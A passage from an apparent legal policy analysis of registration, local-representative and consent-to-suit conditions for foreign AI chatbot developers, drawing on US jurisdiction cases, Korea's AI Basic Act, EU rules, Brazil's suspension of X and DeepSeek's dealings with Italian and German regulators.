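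If Company L's chatbot harms a resident within the country, applying local law is uncontroversial. Different chatbot rules in Company L's own country don't create a real conflict if it can obey both sets of rules. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), British insurers argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain, but the US Supreme Court saw no real conflict because British law did not require them to do what American law prohibited. A real conflict is more likely over evidence. Chinese law forbids companies to give a foreign court data stored in China without official approval, so Chinese developers required to hand over training records on demand could not obey both countries' laws unless they got that approval. Requiring them to consent to suit would not create this conflict.

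A user hurt in Paris raises a harder problem. In *Empagran* (2004), foreign companies that had bought price-fixed vitamins abroad sued in the United States under American competition law. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover claims over harm independent of any effect in the United States, and asked why American law should replace another country's decision about how to protect its own customers. The Constitution also limits which law a state can apply. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), Kansas could hear claims over gas leases in other states but could not apply Kansas law to leases with no connection to Kansas. So even if Company L had consented to suit on any claim, a state court hearing the Paris user's case would probably have to apply French law, with translated statutes and expert witnesses, and use its judges' time to enforce another country's protections.

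### Comity and the choice of court

The US Supreme Court's main warning about foreign defendants came in *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987). A motorcyclist crashed in California, allegedly because a tire exploded, and sued the Taiwanese maker of the tire's tube, which then sought payment from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. The motorcyclist settled, leaving the California courts with a dispute between a Taiwanese company and a Japanese one over valves sold in Taiwan.

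The Court held that it would be unreasonable to make Asahi defend that claim in California. It gave significant weight to the burden of litigating in a foreign legal system, and told judges to consider the interests of other countries whose policies a case affects. But it also recognized that the interests of the claimant and the state will often justify even a serious burden on a foreign defendant. California's interest would have been much stronger if the motorcyclist had still been in the case. The resident suing Company L is in the same position as the motorcyclist was before the settlement.

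*Daimler*, which confined general jurisdiction mainly to a company's home, also concerned a foreign defendant. Twenty-two residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military government kidnap, torture and kill workers. The Supreme Court criticized the appeals court for having "paid little heed to the risks to international comity." It said that in the EU, generally only a company's home country can hear any claim against it. It also noted that, according to the US government, foreign objections to broad American jurisdiction had hampered treaty negotiations on recognizing judgments. A state that claims power over the Paris user's case may therefore make it harder for the local resident to collect a judgment abroad.

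Norfolk Southern used this argument in its 2026 petition, although it is an American railroad. It quoted a 2004 law review article by Charles Rhodes, who wrote that many other nations view American general jurisdiction over disputes with no American link "with abhorrence." That overstates the contrast a little, because other countries also have broad rules. France's Civil Code lets French citizens sue foreigners in France over events outside France. But the claimant must be French, whereas Pennsylvania's rule does not require a local claimant.

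Company L's consent would largely answer the concern in *Asahi* about the burden on a foreign defendant, because a defendant can choose to accept that burden. It would not answer the concern in *Daimler*, because Company L cannot waive France's interest in the Paris user's case. This question did not arise in *Mallory*, where the railroad and every state involved were American. A condition that covers only injuries in the place that imposes it avoids the problem.

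### Why a national condition stands better than a state's

The US Constitution leaves foreign relations to the federal government, and a state law that interferes with them can fail even if no federal statute forbids it. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the case closest to a registration condition. California required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the policies that it or its related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose its licence. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families find unpaid policies. Meanwhile, President Clinton agreed with Germany on a compensation fund of 10 billion marks and a voluntary process for insurance claims.

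The Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four. The agreement with Germany did not expressly override state laws, but the majority found that California was using compulsion where the President had chosen persuasion. The dissenters would have required a clearer statement from the federal government before striking down the law.

California had used access to its market to get information about events that took place abroad decades earlier. Requiring developers to consent to suit over injuries in the state is very different, because states have long decided who pays for accidents within their borders. Such a requirement would probably survive a legal challenge unless the federal government had made a conflicting agreement. It would be more likely to fail if a state targeted developers from one country, or required Canadian developers to set up a local company while the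 United States was promising Canada that they would not have to.

A U.S. state can also create a trade dispute that the national government has to handle. Massachusetts once restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, and the EU and Japan filed WTO complaints against the United States in response. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court found that the law conflicted with federal sanctions and cited those complaints as evidence that it interfered with the President's diplomacy.

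Congress does not face these limits. If it passes a registration law that conflicts with an earlier trade agreement, American courts will apply the later law, though the United States remains answerable to its trading partners for breaching the agreement. Congress also has the wider power over jurisdiction that the Court recognized in *Fuld*. It can weigh the harm to exporters across the country, while New York's legislature has little reason to consider what happens to a California developer if Korea or Brazil retaliates.

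### How governments have reacted

The United States has become the most vocal critic of other countries' digital rules, but its threats have mostly concerned heavier measures than requirements to name a representative. In July 2025, President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. In his letter, he complained mainly about the prosecution of former President Bolsonaro, and also about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Brazil's Supreme Court had suspended X the year before, partly because the company had no legal representative in the country. In August 2025, Trump threatened further tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory.

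That month, according to CCIA, Korea's competition regulator shelved a bill on dominant online platforms after talks with American officials, but would not rule out reviving it. In November 2025 the two governments confirmed a deal in which Korea pledged $350 billion of investment in return for lower tariffs. Korea also promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. In *Korea's Regulatory Discrimination Against US Tech Firms Demands a Solution* (2026), ITIF accuses Korea of breaking that promise within months through its treatment of the online retailer Coupang.

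Korea's AI law took effect on January 22, 2026, with its representative duty intact. Within a week, Trump threatened to raise the tariff on Korean goods from 15 to about 25 percent. According to Bloomingbit's *USTR Chief Greer*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that Korea had not carried out its side of the trade deal, and objected to a new bill on digital services. Those reasons did not include the AI law, though the timing suggests a connection. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, had expected the law to displease Washington too, and noted that Korean companies thought it burdened them more than their foreign competitors.

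In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency tariffs behind many of these threats were illegal. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. In April, Greer told a House committee that the administration wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from Korea, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). In the Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* (2026), Greer says he prefers negotiation but adds, "We have tools at our disposal."

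USTR (2026) published its annual report on foreign trade barriers on March 31. The Korean section grew by three pages to ten, and the additions concerned the exclusion of American companies from AI infrastructure contracts and security certification, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). Lee's *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (2026) reports that Korea's trade ministry replied that it would keep consulting Washington. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, calls the report "a value judgment" about which public policies matter. St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, argues that the administration used tariff threats to make countries give up legitimate laws.

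The US Commerce Department has been more practical about the AI representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check whether they need one and does not call the duty a trade barrier. This is one country's experience, and American officials could change their minds if Korea began fining companies. So far, industry groups have complained about the duty to appoint a representative, but the tariff threats have concerned investment, platform rules, taxes and court orders against American companies.

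### The reciprocity argument

American developers have the most to lose if other countries copy an American registration condition, because they sell so widely abroad. CCIA puts American exports of services that can be delivered online at $729.7 billion in 2024, $282 billion more than imports. If Congress requires Company L to name an agent and accept lawsuits in American courts, Company L's government can demand the same from every American chatbot company, and could cite the American law in reply to any complaint from USTR.

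The EU, Korea, Japan and Brazil already require some foreign technology companies to name a local representative, so American developers would face this demand even if the United States did not make it. This is the usual defense of an American requirement, and it is convincing when the requirement is only to name an agent. Even if many countries required an agent, the cost would be small for most companies. At $300 per agent, a developer selling in 50 countries would pay $15,000 a year. That is almost nothing for Company L, but it is 5 percent of revenue for a developer with 4,000 users at $75 each, which is another reason to exempt the smallest developers.

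The reply only partly covers a requirement to consent to local claims, because most existing duties serve regulators and do not make a company accept private lawsuits. If the United States imposed such a requirement, it could encourage other countries to do the same. American developers would not lose much, though, since courts in Ontario and Delhi have already accepted jurisdiction over OpenAI without registration.

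The reply fails for general jurisdiction. Few countries now require a foreign company to accept every claim from anywhere in the world as a condition of entry. If 50 countries copied Pennsylvania's rule, a user hurt in Ohio by the chatbot of an Ohio company registered in all of them could choose among 50 foreign courts, and the company would have to plan for the one most generous to plaintiffs. American officials would have little basis for objecting, since the rule is already law in a US state.

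## Setting and enforcing the duty to appoint a local representative

Trading partners object less to the duty to appoint a local representative than to any other registration condition. South Korea, the European Union and Brazil each define the duty differently, and companies' compliance has varied widely.

### Who must appoint a representative in South Korea

Article 36 of Korea's AI Basic Act applies to foreign AI businesses that have no address or office in the country. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains that the decree implementing the act sets four tests. A business must appoint a representative if it meets any one of them:

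- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in that year was at least 10 billion won.
- It averaged at least 1 million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year.
- The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation.

Suppose Company L's local market is South Korea. Its 400,000 users there would fall short of the user threshold even if all of them logged in every day. But Company L earns $30 million from its Korean users alone, which exceeds the revenue threshold of 10 billion won, or $6.6 million by the International Trade Administration's conversion. It must therefore appoint a representative.

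The total-revenue test is less predictable. It counts the headquarters' worldwide sales, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. If all 10 million of Company L's users pay $75 a year, its worldwide revenue is $750 million. The International Trade Administration puts 1 trillion won at $662 million, while Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, puts it at $751 million. Company L would be over the 1 trillion won threshold at the first exchange rate and just under it at the second. The decree uses the previous year's average rate, and the lawyer 이 warns that exchange rates alone can change whether a company is covered. A threshold based on local revenue would be more stable, because local users mostly pay in local currency.

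The AI-revenue test applies to paid services while they are still small. At $75 a user, a chatbot reaches 10 billion won with about 88,000 subscribers worldwide. A free chatbot with 900,000 Korean users a day and little revenue does not need a representative, although its users would have just as much trouble reaching the company. A legislature concerned with injured users should set the user threshold much lower than Korea's, perhaps at 50,000 a month.

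The think tank ITIF wants Korea to drop the revenue and user thresholds. It proposes basing stricter oversight on whether the government classes a system as high-impact, the act's term for AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields. That would suit a representative who handles only safety paperwork. The change would probably exempt Company L, since the act's list of fields includes energy, medical devices, hiring and school assessment but not companionship. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives the list in English.

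The test based on an earlier fine lets the ministry apply the duty to a small company that has already caused problems. But the ministry must first deliver an order and a fine to a company abroad that has no local contact, so the test works mainly against companies that respond to the ministry's letters.

### What the Korean representative does

Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists three tasks for the representative. It submits the results of safety measures for the largest AI systems, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the developer's safety measures for high-impact systems. The lawyer 이 adds that the last task includes checking that the developer's documents are accurate and up to date.

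Company L's representative would have almost nothing to do. The largest systems are those trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and in September 2025 the government knew of no model that had reached that level. A companion chatbot is also unlikely to be high-impact. Company L would still have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the representative has no tasks related to that duty. The revenue tests therefore require some companies to appoint a representative whose tasks do not cover their products.

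The representative can be a person or company of any nationality but must have a Korean address and be able to deal with users and officials in Korean. The developer reports the representative's name, address, phone number and email to the ministry and publishes them on its website. This helps a claimant identify someone connected with the company, even if the representative cannot accept a lawsuit.

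Under article 36, if the representative breaks the law in carrying out its tasks, the breach counts as the developer's own. The article does not make the representative responsible for the developer's breaches, so a Korean law firm can take the job without answering for what its client's chatbot does. Article 36 does not support the trade group CCIA's view that the representative is liable, or the law firm Cooley's description of the representative as "legally responsible" for responding to government inquiries.

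### Fines and filings so far

A developer that fails to appoint a representative can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The decree sets the fine at 20 million won for every violation, including the first. The lawyer 이 thinks this is strict because a first offender gets no discount. However, a company also pays no more for a third violation than for its first. Company L would pay about $13,000, the amount that 177 of its Korean users spend in a year.

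The ministry has deferred fines and most investigations for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a violation of human rights. Officials told Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, that companies still had to appoint a representative during this period.

When Son reported in spring 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign AI company that had filed a local representative in South Korea. It named its Korean subsidiary, with a legal executive at its American headquarters as the responsible person. 이 (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* that Anthropic was still the only company that had finished on August 7, more than six months after the duty began. Google was correcting the application it had submitted, and OpenAI had not completed its filing. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies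 before the end of the year to ask why they were slow and urge them to file.

The low fine is only part of the explanation. An official told Son that companies worried less about the penalty than about how complying with Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. The official said they were also still working out how much authority a representative should have. People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that companies saw no urgency because they were already talking to the ministry. Some may also be waiting for the rules to change. The ministry's research agency has commissioned a study of who should appoint a representative and what the job should cover. A bill introduced in May 2026 would require companies to report a change of representative, use a Korean subsidiary if they have one, and keep a named contact available at all times.

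Companies with a Korean subsidiary could also argue that the duty does not apply to them, since article 36 covers only businesses without an address or office in the country. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the duty depends on who actually runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it may need a representative even if it has a subsidiary in Seoul. This reading makes sense, but the article's wording does not clearly support it. A drafter can avoid the problem by placing the duty on "the company that operates the system" when that company has no office in the country, even if its affiliates do.

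### Shell agents and Korea's privacy law

Korea had learned from its privacy and telecommunications laws that a company can name a representative who exists mostly on paper. In 2021 the lawmaker Kim Young-sik complained that several foreign companies' agents shared one address. The agents were companies set up at similar times with the stated purpose of acting as domestic agents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'*. The next year, seven civic groups went to the office of Meta's agent in Seoul to deliver an opinion on Meta's privacy policy and found it closed, with nobody there, The Asia Business Daily reported.

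The legislature responded by requiring companies with a local subsidiary to appoint it as their agent. It added this rule to the Telecommunications Business Act in 2022 and later to the Personal Information Protection Act, where it took effect on October 2, 2025. Headquarters must also supervise the subsidiary's work in that role. The maximum fine is 20 million won, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* (Future of Privacy Forum).

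A week before the privacy rule took effect, the Personal Information Protection Commission told 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, PayPal, Roblox, Shein and Spotify, to replace their outside agents with their Korean subsidiaries by April 2, 2026. The outside agents were law firms or separate companies. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had already named their subsidiaries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives*. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on April 1.

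OpenAI met the privacy deadline a day early, but four months later it had not completed its filing under the AI law. The fines are too similar to explain the difference. The privacy commission publicly named each company, told it whom to appoint, set a date, and could check the result by reading the company's privacy policy. The AI ministry deferred enforcement and was still discussing what authority the representative should have. One company's behavior is weak evidence, but it fits the results of Japan's registration drive.

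The subsidiary rule makes it harder to use a shell company as the representative, but Company L has no Korean subsidiary and could still name a law firm. A legislature can deal with unstaffed offices more directly by requiring the representative to answer messages within a fixed time, such as five working days, and testing this with an occasional letter.

A separate duty to appoint a local representative, under Korea's e-commerce law, begins on January 21, 2027. Lee reports that it applies to foreign online sellers and platforms with worldwide sales of at least 1 trillion won or an average of 1 million Korean users a month. The Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition and consumer regulator, can also require a representative from a smaller company that has broken the law and harmed consumers, or seems likely to. Representatives will handle consumer disputes as well as official notices.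 The commission is allowing a three-month grace period but has kept the January deadline, and an official warned that companies that miss it will face immediate investigation.

The commission met OpenAI in October to explain the rule, so one AI developer may soon need representatives under three Korean laws with different thresholds and tasks. It may be able to appoint the same subsidiary for all three. A single registration for all the regulators would save work for them and the developer, and give the public one place to look.

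### Authorised representatives under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires two groups of developers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. Article 22 covers developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the duties for these systems until at least December 2027. Article 54 covers developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and has applied since August 2025.

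Neither article has a revenue or user threshold. Article 54 instead exempts developers that release a model free under an open-source licence and publish its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A developer abroad who posts a small model online on these terms therefore doesn't have to appoint a representative.

Whether Company L needs a representative under the AI Act depends on how it built its chatbot. If it trained its own general-purpose model, article 54 applies. If it uses another company's model, the duty falls on that company. The chatbot is probably not high-risk, so in that case Company L could have 400,000 users in France without needing an AI Act representative.

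The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years, and gives them to regulators on request. The written mandate that appoints the representative must let regulators contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer. These duties go further than the Korean representative's because this representative must hold the documents, so a regulator can read them without waiting for someone abroad to reply.

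A representative must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, and must tell the regulator why. This gives a commercial representative a reason not to ignore violations, since staying on could implicate it in them. But it also removes the regulator's local contact during a dispute, when the regulator most needs one. A drafter who copies the rule should keep the resigning representative's address valid for official notices and court papers until the developer names a successor.

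The penalties are far higher than Korea's. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Company L, 3 percent would be $22.5 million.

### Whether the representative is liable

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries from outside the EU, such as social networks and hosting services, to name a legal representative in a member state where they offer their service. The representative must have enough authority and resources to cooperate with regulators. Unlike the Korean act, article 13 allows the representative itself to be held liable if the intermediary breaks the Digital Services Act. A chatbot that writes its own replies may not be an intermediary, so article 13 may not cover Company L.

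Commercial representatives take such jobs, although CCIA feared that nobody independent would in Korea. Telegram, the messaging service based in Dubai, appointed a specialist firm in Brussels, so Belgium's regulator supervises Telegram. Representatives presumably charge for the risk and ask their clients to cover any losses. A small developer with little money would find it harder to persuade a firm to represent it.

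The act also gives companies a reason to appoint a representative. An intermediary from outside the EU that has one generally answers to the regulator of the country where the representative is based, while an intermediary without one can face the regulators of all 27 member states. An AI law in a federal country could similarly let registered developers deal with one regulator and leave unregistered developers to deal with each state's.

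The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many companies from outside the EU to appoint a representative. Regulators can contact the representative about the company's compliance, as can people whose data the company uses. One of the regulation's introductory notes states that the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company does not comply.

In *Rondon v. LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK* (2021), a claimant tried to turn that note into a right to sue the representative. The American company World Compliance ran a database that banks and others used to check people for links to financial crime. Rondon objected to his profile in the database but sued the company's British representative instead of the company itself. The English High Court struck out the claim. The judge accepted that a representative does more than forward mail, since it has its own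 duties to keep records and cooperate with regulators. But the GDPR's binding articles did not make the representative liable for the company's breaches, and the judge thought legislators would have said so clearly if they had intended such an unusual result. The EU's data-protection regulators had taken the same view in 2019 guidance.

The decision does not bind courts in the EU, but its reasoning is convincing. A legislature that wants the representative to be liable should say so in an operative section, as the Digital Services Act does, and state whether private claimants can rely on it. The EU's new product liability rules do give injured people claims against some authorised representatives.

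Regulators can still punish a company for having no representative. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for not appointing one. The website published people's addresses and phone numbers, and people in the Netherlands who wanted their details removed had nobody in the EU to contact. The fine was about 40 times the amount Korea's decree sets.

### Brazil's suspension of X

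On August 30, 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the social network X. Months earlier, he had ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X called the orders censorship and refused to carry out some of them. Moraes fined the company and threatened to arrest its legal representative in Brazil. On August 17, X closed its Brazilian office, saying it was protecting its staff.

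Brazil's Civil Code requires a foreign company authorised to operate there to keep a permanent representative with power to receive court summonses. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new one, and ordered the platform blocked in Brazil when it did not. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the order. The order also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for people who reached X through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Moraes initially ordered Apple and Google to remove such tools from their app stores, but withdrew that part within hours.

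Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk controls through SpaceX, and had about 18 million reais taken from X's and Starlink's accounts to cover fines. Starlink had different shareholders from X and did not run the social network. Legislatures should decide whether an affiliate must pay for a developer's breach, rather than leave that decision to a judge in the middle of a confrontation.

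X gave way in September. It blocked the accounts, paid fines totaling 28.6 million reais (about $5 million), and appointed a representative, the same person Moraes had threatened with arrest. Moraes lifted the block on X on October 8, after 39 days.

The block worked, but X stood to lose about 20 million users in Brazil, and Moraes also held its money. The missing representative was only one of the reasons for the order, so the case does not show that a court would block a company for that alone. It does suggest that losing a market puts much more pressure on a company than a small fine does. If Company L makes $6 million a year in profit from a market, each day of a block costs it about $16,000, more than the whole Korean fine. A block would also cut off 400,000 people who have done nothing wrong, so a law should require a warning, a deadline and a judge's approval first.

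Brazil has since made the duty broader and more explicit. In June 2025 its Supreme Court ruled on when internet platforms are liable for users' posts. The court also required platforms operating in Brazil to have a local company as their representative, with full power to answer in court, obey judicial orders and pay fines. The ruling fills gaps in the law until Congress legislates.

Brazil's Congress then passed a law protecting children online, which has applied since March 2026. It covers digital products and services aimed at children or likely to attract them, wherever the supplier is based. The supplier must keep a legal representative in Brazil with power to accept papers in any lawsuit or administrative proceeding and take on the foreign company's responsibilities toward public authorities. Fines can reach 10 percent of a corporate group's Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais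 per violation, and a court can suspend or ban the service.

The law probably covers Company L, because children can easily use a companion chatbot, as the suit over the nine-year-old PolyBuzz user shows, and Brazil has no revenue or user threshold that would exempt a smaller company. Company L's maximum fine would be 10 percent of $30 million, or $3 million, for each violation, more than 200 times what it would pay in Korea.

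### Accepting private lawsuits

A Korean representative probably has no authority to accept service of private lawsuits. None of the three tasks the AI Basic Act gives it involves court papers. The agent under Korea's privacy law handles the work of a privacy officer, reports of data breaches, and requests for documents, according to an English text in Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*. The representatives under the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act answer to regulators, so a claimant may still have to find another way to serve the developer.

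Germany closed this gap for data protection with one sentence. Section 44 of its Federal Data Protection Act treats a company's GDPR representative as authorised to accept court papers in civil cases that people bring over the use of their data. A claimant in Rondon's position in Germany still could not make the representative pay, but could start a case against the American company by serving its representative. An AI law could copy the idea:

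> A developer's local representative is also its agent for service of process in any civil action alleging that the developer's artificial intelligence system caused injury in this country. Acting as agent does not make the representative liable for the developer's conduct.

The Brazilian children's law similarly gives one representative both jobs. This suits a developer like Company L, which pays one firm and updates one register entry. A large developer may prefer to split the work, because a regulator asking about training data needs someone who can get answers from engineers, while a claimant only needs someone at the registered address who forwards the papers promptly. The law should allow either arrangement but require the register to show who accepts lawsuits.

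A representative who must hold technical documents and answer a regulator's questions should be required at a higher threshold than an agent for service. Such a representative costs much more and makes sense only for developers whose systems the regulator supervises. Korea bases this duty on revenue, so it covers companies with nothing to report. The AI LEAD Act also errs, by setting no threshold even for appointing an agent for service.

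### Whether local staff become hostages

Technology companies and civil liberties groups object that a government can threaten a company's local staff to force the company to obey orders to remove lawful speech or hand over a user's data. Some laws that require a local presence do seem designed to make this possible.

Rules that India issued in February 2021 require every social network with more than 5 million Indian users to appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India. The officer can be personally liable if the company fails to take the required care over what users post. That May, Delhi police visited Twitter's offices after the company had labeled a ruling-party spokesman's post as manipulated media. In June, police in Uttar Pradesh summoned the head of Twitter India over a video that users had shared. The executive replied that the Indian company did not control what appeared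 on the site, and a court in Karnataka set the summons aside in July.

In Russia, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny on September 17, 2021, the first day of parliamentary elections, after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. The Washington Post later reported that agents had gone to the Moscow home of Google's senior executive in Russia and given the company 24 hours to take down the app or the executive would go to prison. Google moved the executive to a hotel, but the agents found the executive there.

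These threats did not depend on a duty to appoint anyone. Russia's law requiring large foreign internet companies to open a local office did not apply until January 2022, more than three months after the app disappeared. A few weeks before India issued its rules, it warned Twitter, which was resisting orders to block accounts during farmers' protests, that its employees could go to prison for up to seven years. A government willing to do this can threaten whoever the company already has in the country. The duty matters more for a company with nobody there, because it gives officials someone to threaten, and Russia and India evidently saw value in having more such people.

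The risk also exists in democracies with independent courts, such as Brazil, where Moraes threatened to arrest X's representative. X had disobeyed court orders, and many legal systems let judges jail people for contempt. But the representative did not run the social network, and jailing someone for a decision made in another country is hard to justify.

The strength of the objection depends on what the law requires the representative to do. A law firm that only receives and forwards papers is a poor hostage. It cannot remove a post or change how a chatbot replies, the developer may not care much what happens to it, and most governments would be embarrassed to arrest a lawyer for accepting legal papers. A senior employee with the power to carry out orders is a much better hostage. Korea's move from outside agents to subsidiaries therefore strengthens the objection, even though it dealt with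 a real problem of empty offices.

A legislature can reduce the danger by requiring the representative to be a company or partnership rather than a named individual, and by limiting its liability to fines for its own failures, such as not forwarding a notice. Orders to change or withdraw a system should be addressed to the developer, with the representative only receiving them on its behalf. The law should also let the representative resign on reasonable notice without penalty. These limits would not bind Russia, but they would make it much harder for a government that wanted to threaten employees to cite an American or European law as precedent.

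Under these limits, regulators cannot put pressure on anyone who is able to make the developer comply, so they lose some leverage. They can regain it by putting the developer's money at stake. A deposit, or the prospect of losing the market, gives Company L a reason to obey a lawful order without putting anyone at risk of arrest.

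## Providing for developers that never register

A developer with no staff or property in a country may ignore its registration law and keep selling there. A badly designed condition leaves that developer better off than a competitor that obeyed.

### How a condition can reward defiance

In a 2012 article that Norfolk Southern quotes in its petition, the law professor Carol Andrews observed that a company that defied American registration laws "could face lesser jurisdictional consequences" than one that complied.

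Until the *Cepec* decision in 2016, registering in Delaware exposed a company to more lawsuits than doing business there without registering. Delaware's courts treated registration as consent to be sued there over any claim. But a company that does business there without registering appoints the Secretary of State as its agent only for lawsuits over its Delaware business, under the Delaware Code's *Service of process on nonqualifying foreign corporations* (2021). Before *Cepec*, a company that injured someone in Florida therefore risked a Delaware lawsuit over the injury only if it had registered in Delaware.

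How much a developer gains by not registering depends on the condition. If the register requires only an agent, Company L saves a few hundred dollars a year by staying off it. If the register also requires consent to local claims, Company L keeps the chance to delay a $12 million case, which is worth perhaps $1.2 million before any interest the court adds. If it requires consent to general jurisdiction, Company L avoids every claim by users elsewhere, and if it requires a $12 million deposit, Company L saves $600,000 a year. The deposit does the most to get claimants paid, so a legislature that requires one needs the strongest provisions for developers that don't register.

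### Penalties that an online developer can ignore

An unregistered company usually cannot sue in the state's courts until it registers and pays the fees it missed, and it may also owe a fine. Delaware's fine is $200 to $500 for each offense.

Losing access to state courts matters less to Company L than to a building contractor that has to sue customers who don't pay, because Company L charges $75 by card in advance. Its contracts generally remain valid, and it can still defend itself if sued. If it ever needs to sue in state court, it can register then. Even without registering, it could bring a copyright or trademark claim in federal court, because a state cannot bar claims under federal law. A $500 fine would be less than what seven subscribers pay.

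Raising the fine does not help if nobody can collect it, and the injunction in Title IV of the AI LEAD Act does not help if nobody can enforce it.

### Treating an unregistered launch as consent

A state can remove much of the reward for not registering by treating anyone who offers an AI system without registering as having agreed to answer the same claims in its courts as a registered developer. The Supreme Court approved a similar rule for drivers in *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927). Under a Massachusetts law, an out-of-state motorist who used the state's roads appointed a state official to accept court papers in suits over accidents there. The Court stressed that the law was limited to those accidents and required notice to the driver. A rule limited to injuries that Company L's chatbot causes in the state would have a similar legal basis.

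Notice is harder to arrange when the defendant is abroad. In *Wuchter v. Pizzutti* (1928), the Court struck down New Jersey's version of the motorist law because it did not require anyone to tell the driver about the lawsuit. But if an AI law requires an official to mail the papers to Shanghai, the mailing becomes part of service, and the Hague Service Convention probably applies under the reasoning in *Schlunk*. A drafter could try to avoid this by having the official notify the developer through a company with a local address that already deals with the developer, such as an app store. A judge might still doubt that the message would arrive, so a careful claimant would also serve the developer under the Convention.

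This rule suits developers like Company L that choose to sell in the jurisdiction. It gives the resident a court to sue in and a way to serve the papers, but it does not make Company L pay or register. To make it do either, the government has to threaten its income or its access to users.

### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's dealings with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer, show what happens when a regulator can address orders only to the developer. DeepSeek had no offices outside China, and its chatbot was free.

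On January 28, 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The authority found that the app was gone, but the website still worked for existing users, and new ones could try to sign up. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy and had broken several rules, including the duty to appoint an EU representative. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

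More than ten months later, on December 10, 2025, staff at Italy's competition and consumer authority greeted the chatbot in Italian and it replied in the same language, according to a footnote in the authority's decision on DeepSeek (AGCM, 2025). The press release announcing the privacy order had described DeepSeek as blocked, but the order was addressed to DeepSeek, not to internet providers.

The consumer authority did rather better when it investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. DeepSeek did not respond to the first notice, in April 2025, so the authority published it in its weekly bulletin in June, according to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the list of commitments its Milan lawyers filed that September. DeepSeek asked to see the file in August and attended a hearing. It promised permanent warnings in Italian and a full Italian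 translation of its terms, shown to anyone with an Italian internet address. The authority accepted these commitments and closed the case without finding a breach.

One authority wanted a warning, which DeepSeek could easily add, but complying with the other's privacy order meant giving up its Italian users or changing where it kept their data. One company's conduct is weak evidence, but developers are probably more likely to cooperate when compliance is easy, which is another reason to make the registration condition easy to meet.

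DeepSeek's commitments may also help claimants. Under *Pammer*, a trader's use of a language other than its own is a sign that it directs its business at a country. DeepSeek told one regulator it had no plans to enter Italy, but it now has terms written for Italians.

### App stores, payments and network blocks

DeepSeek ignored a May 2025 request from Berlin's data-protection commissioner to withdraw its app from Germany or make its data transfers to China lawful. In June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). She chose not to fine DeepSeek because she could not have enforced the fine in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*.

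A store that receives such a notice must review the complaint but does not have to agree with it. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, the app was still available in August, Google had said it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not replied. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this method makes the stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could become illegal in one EU country while remaining lawful in another.

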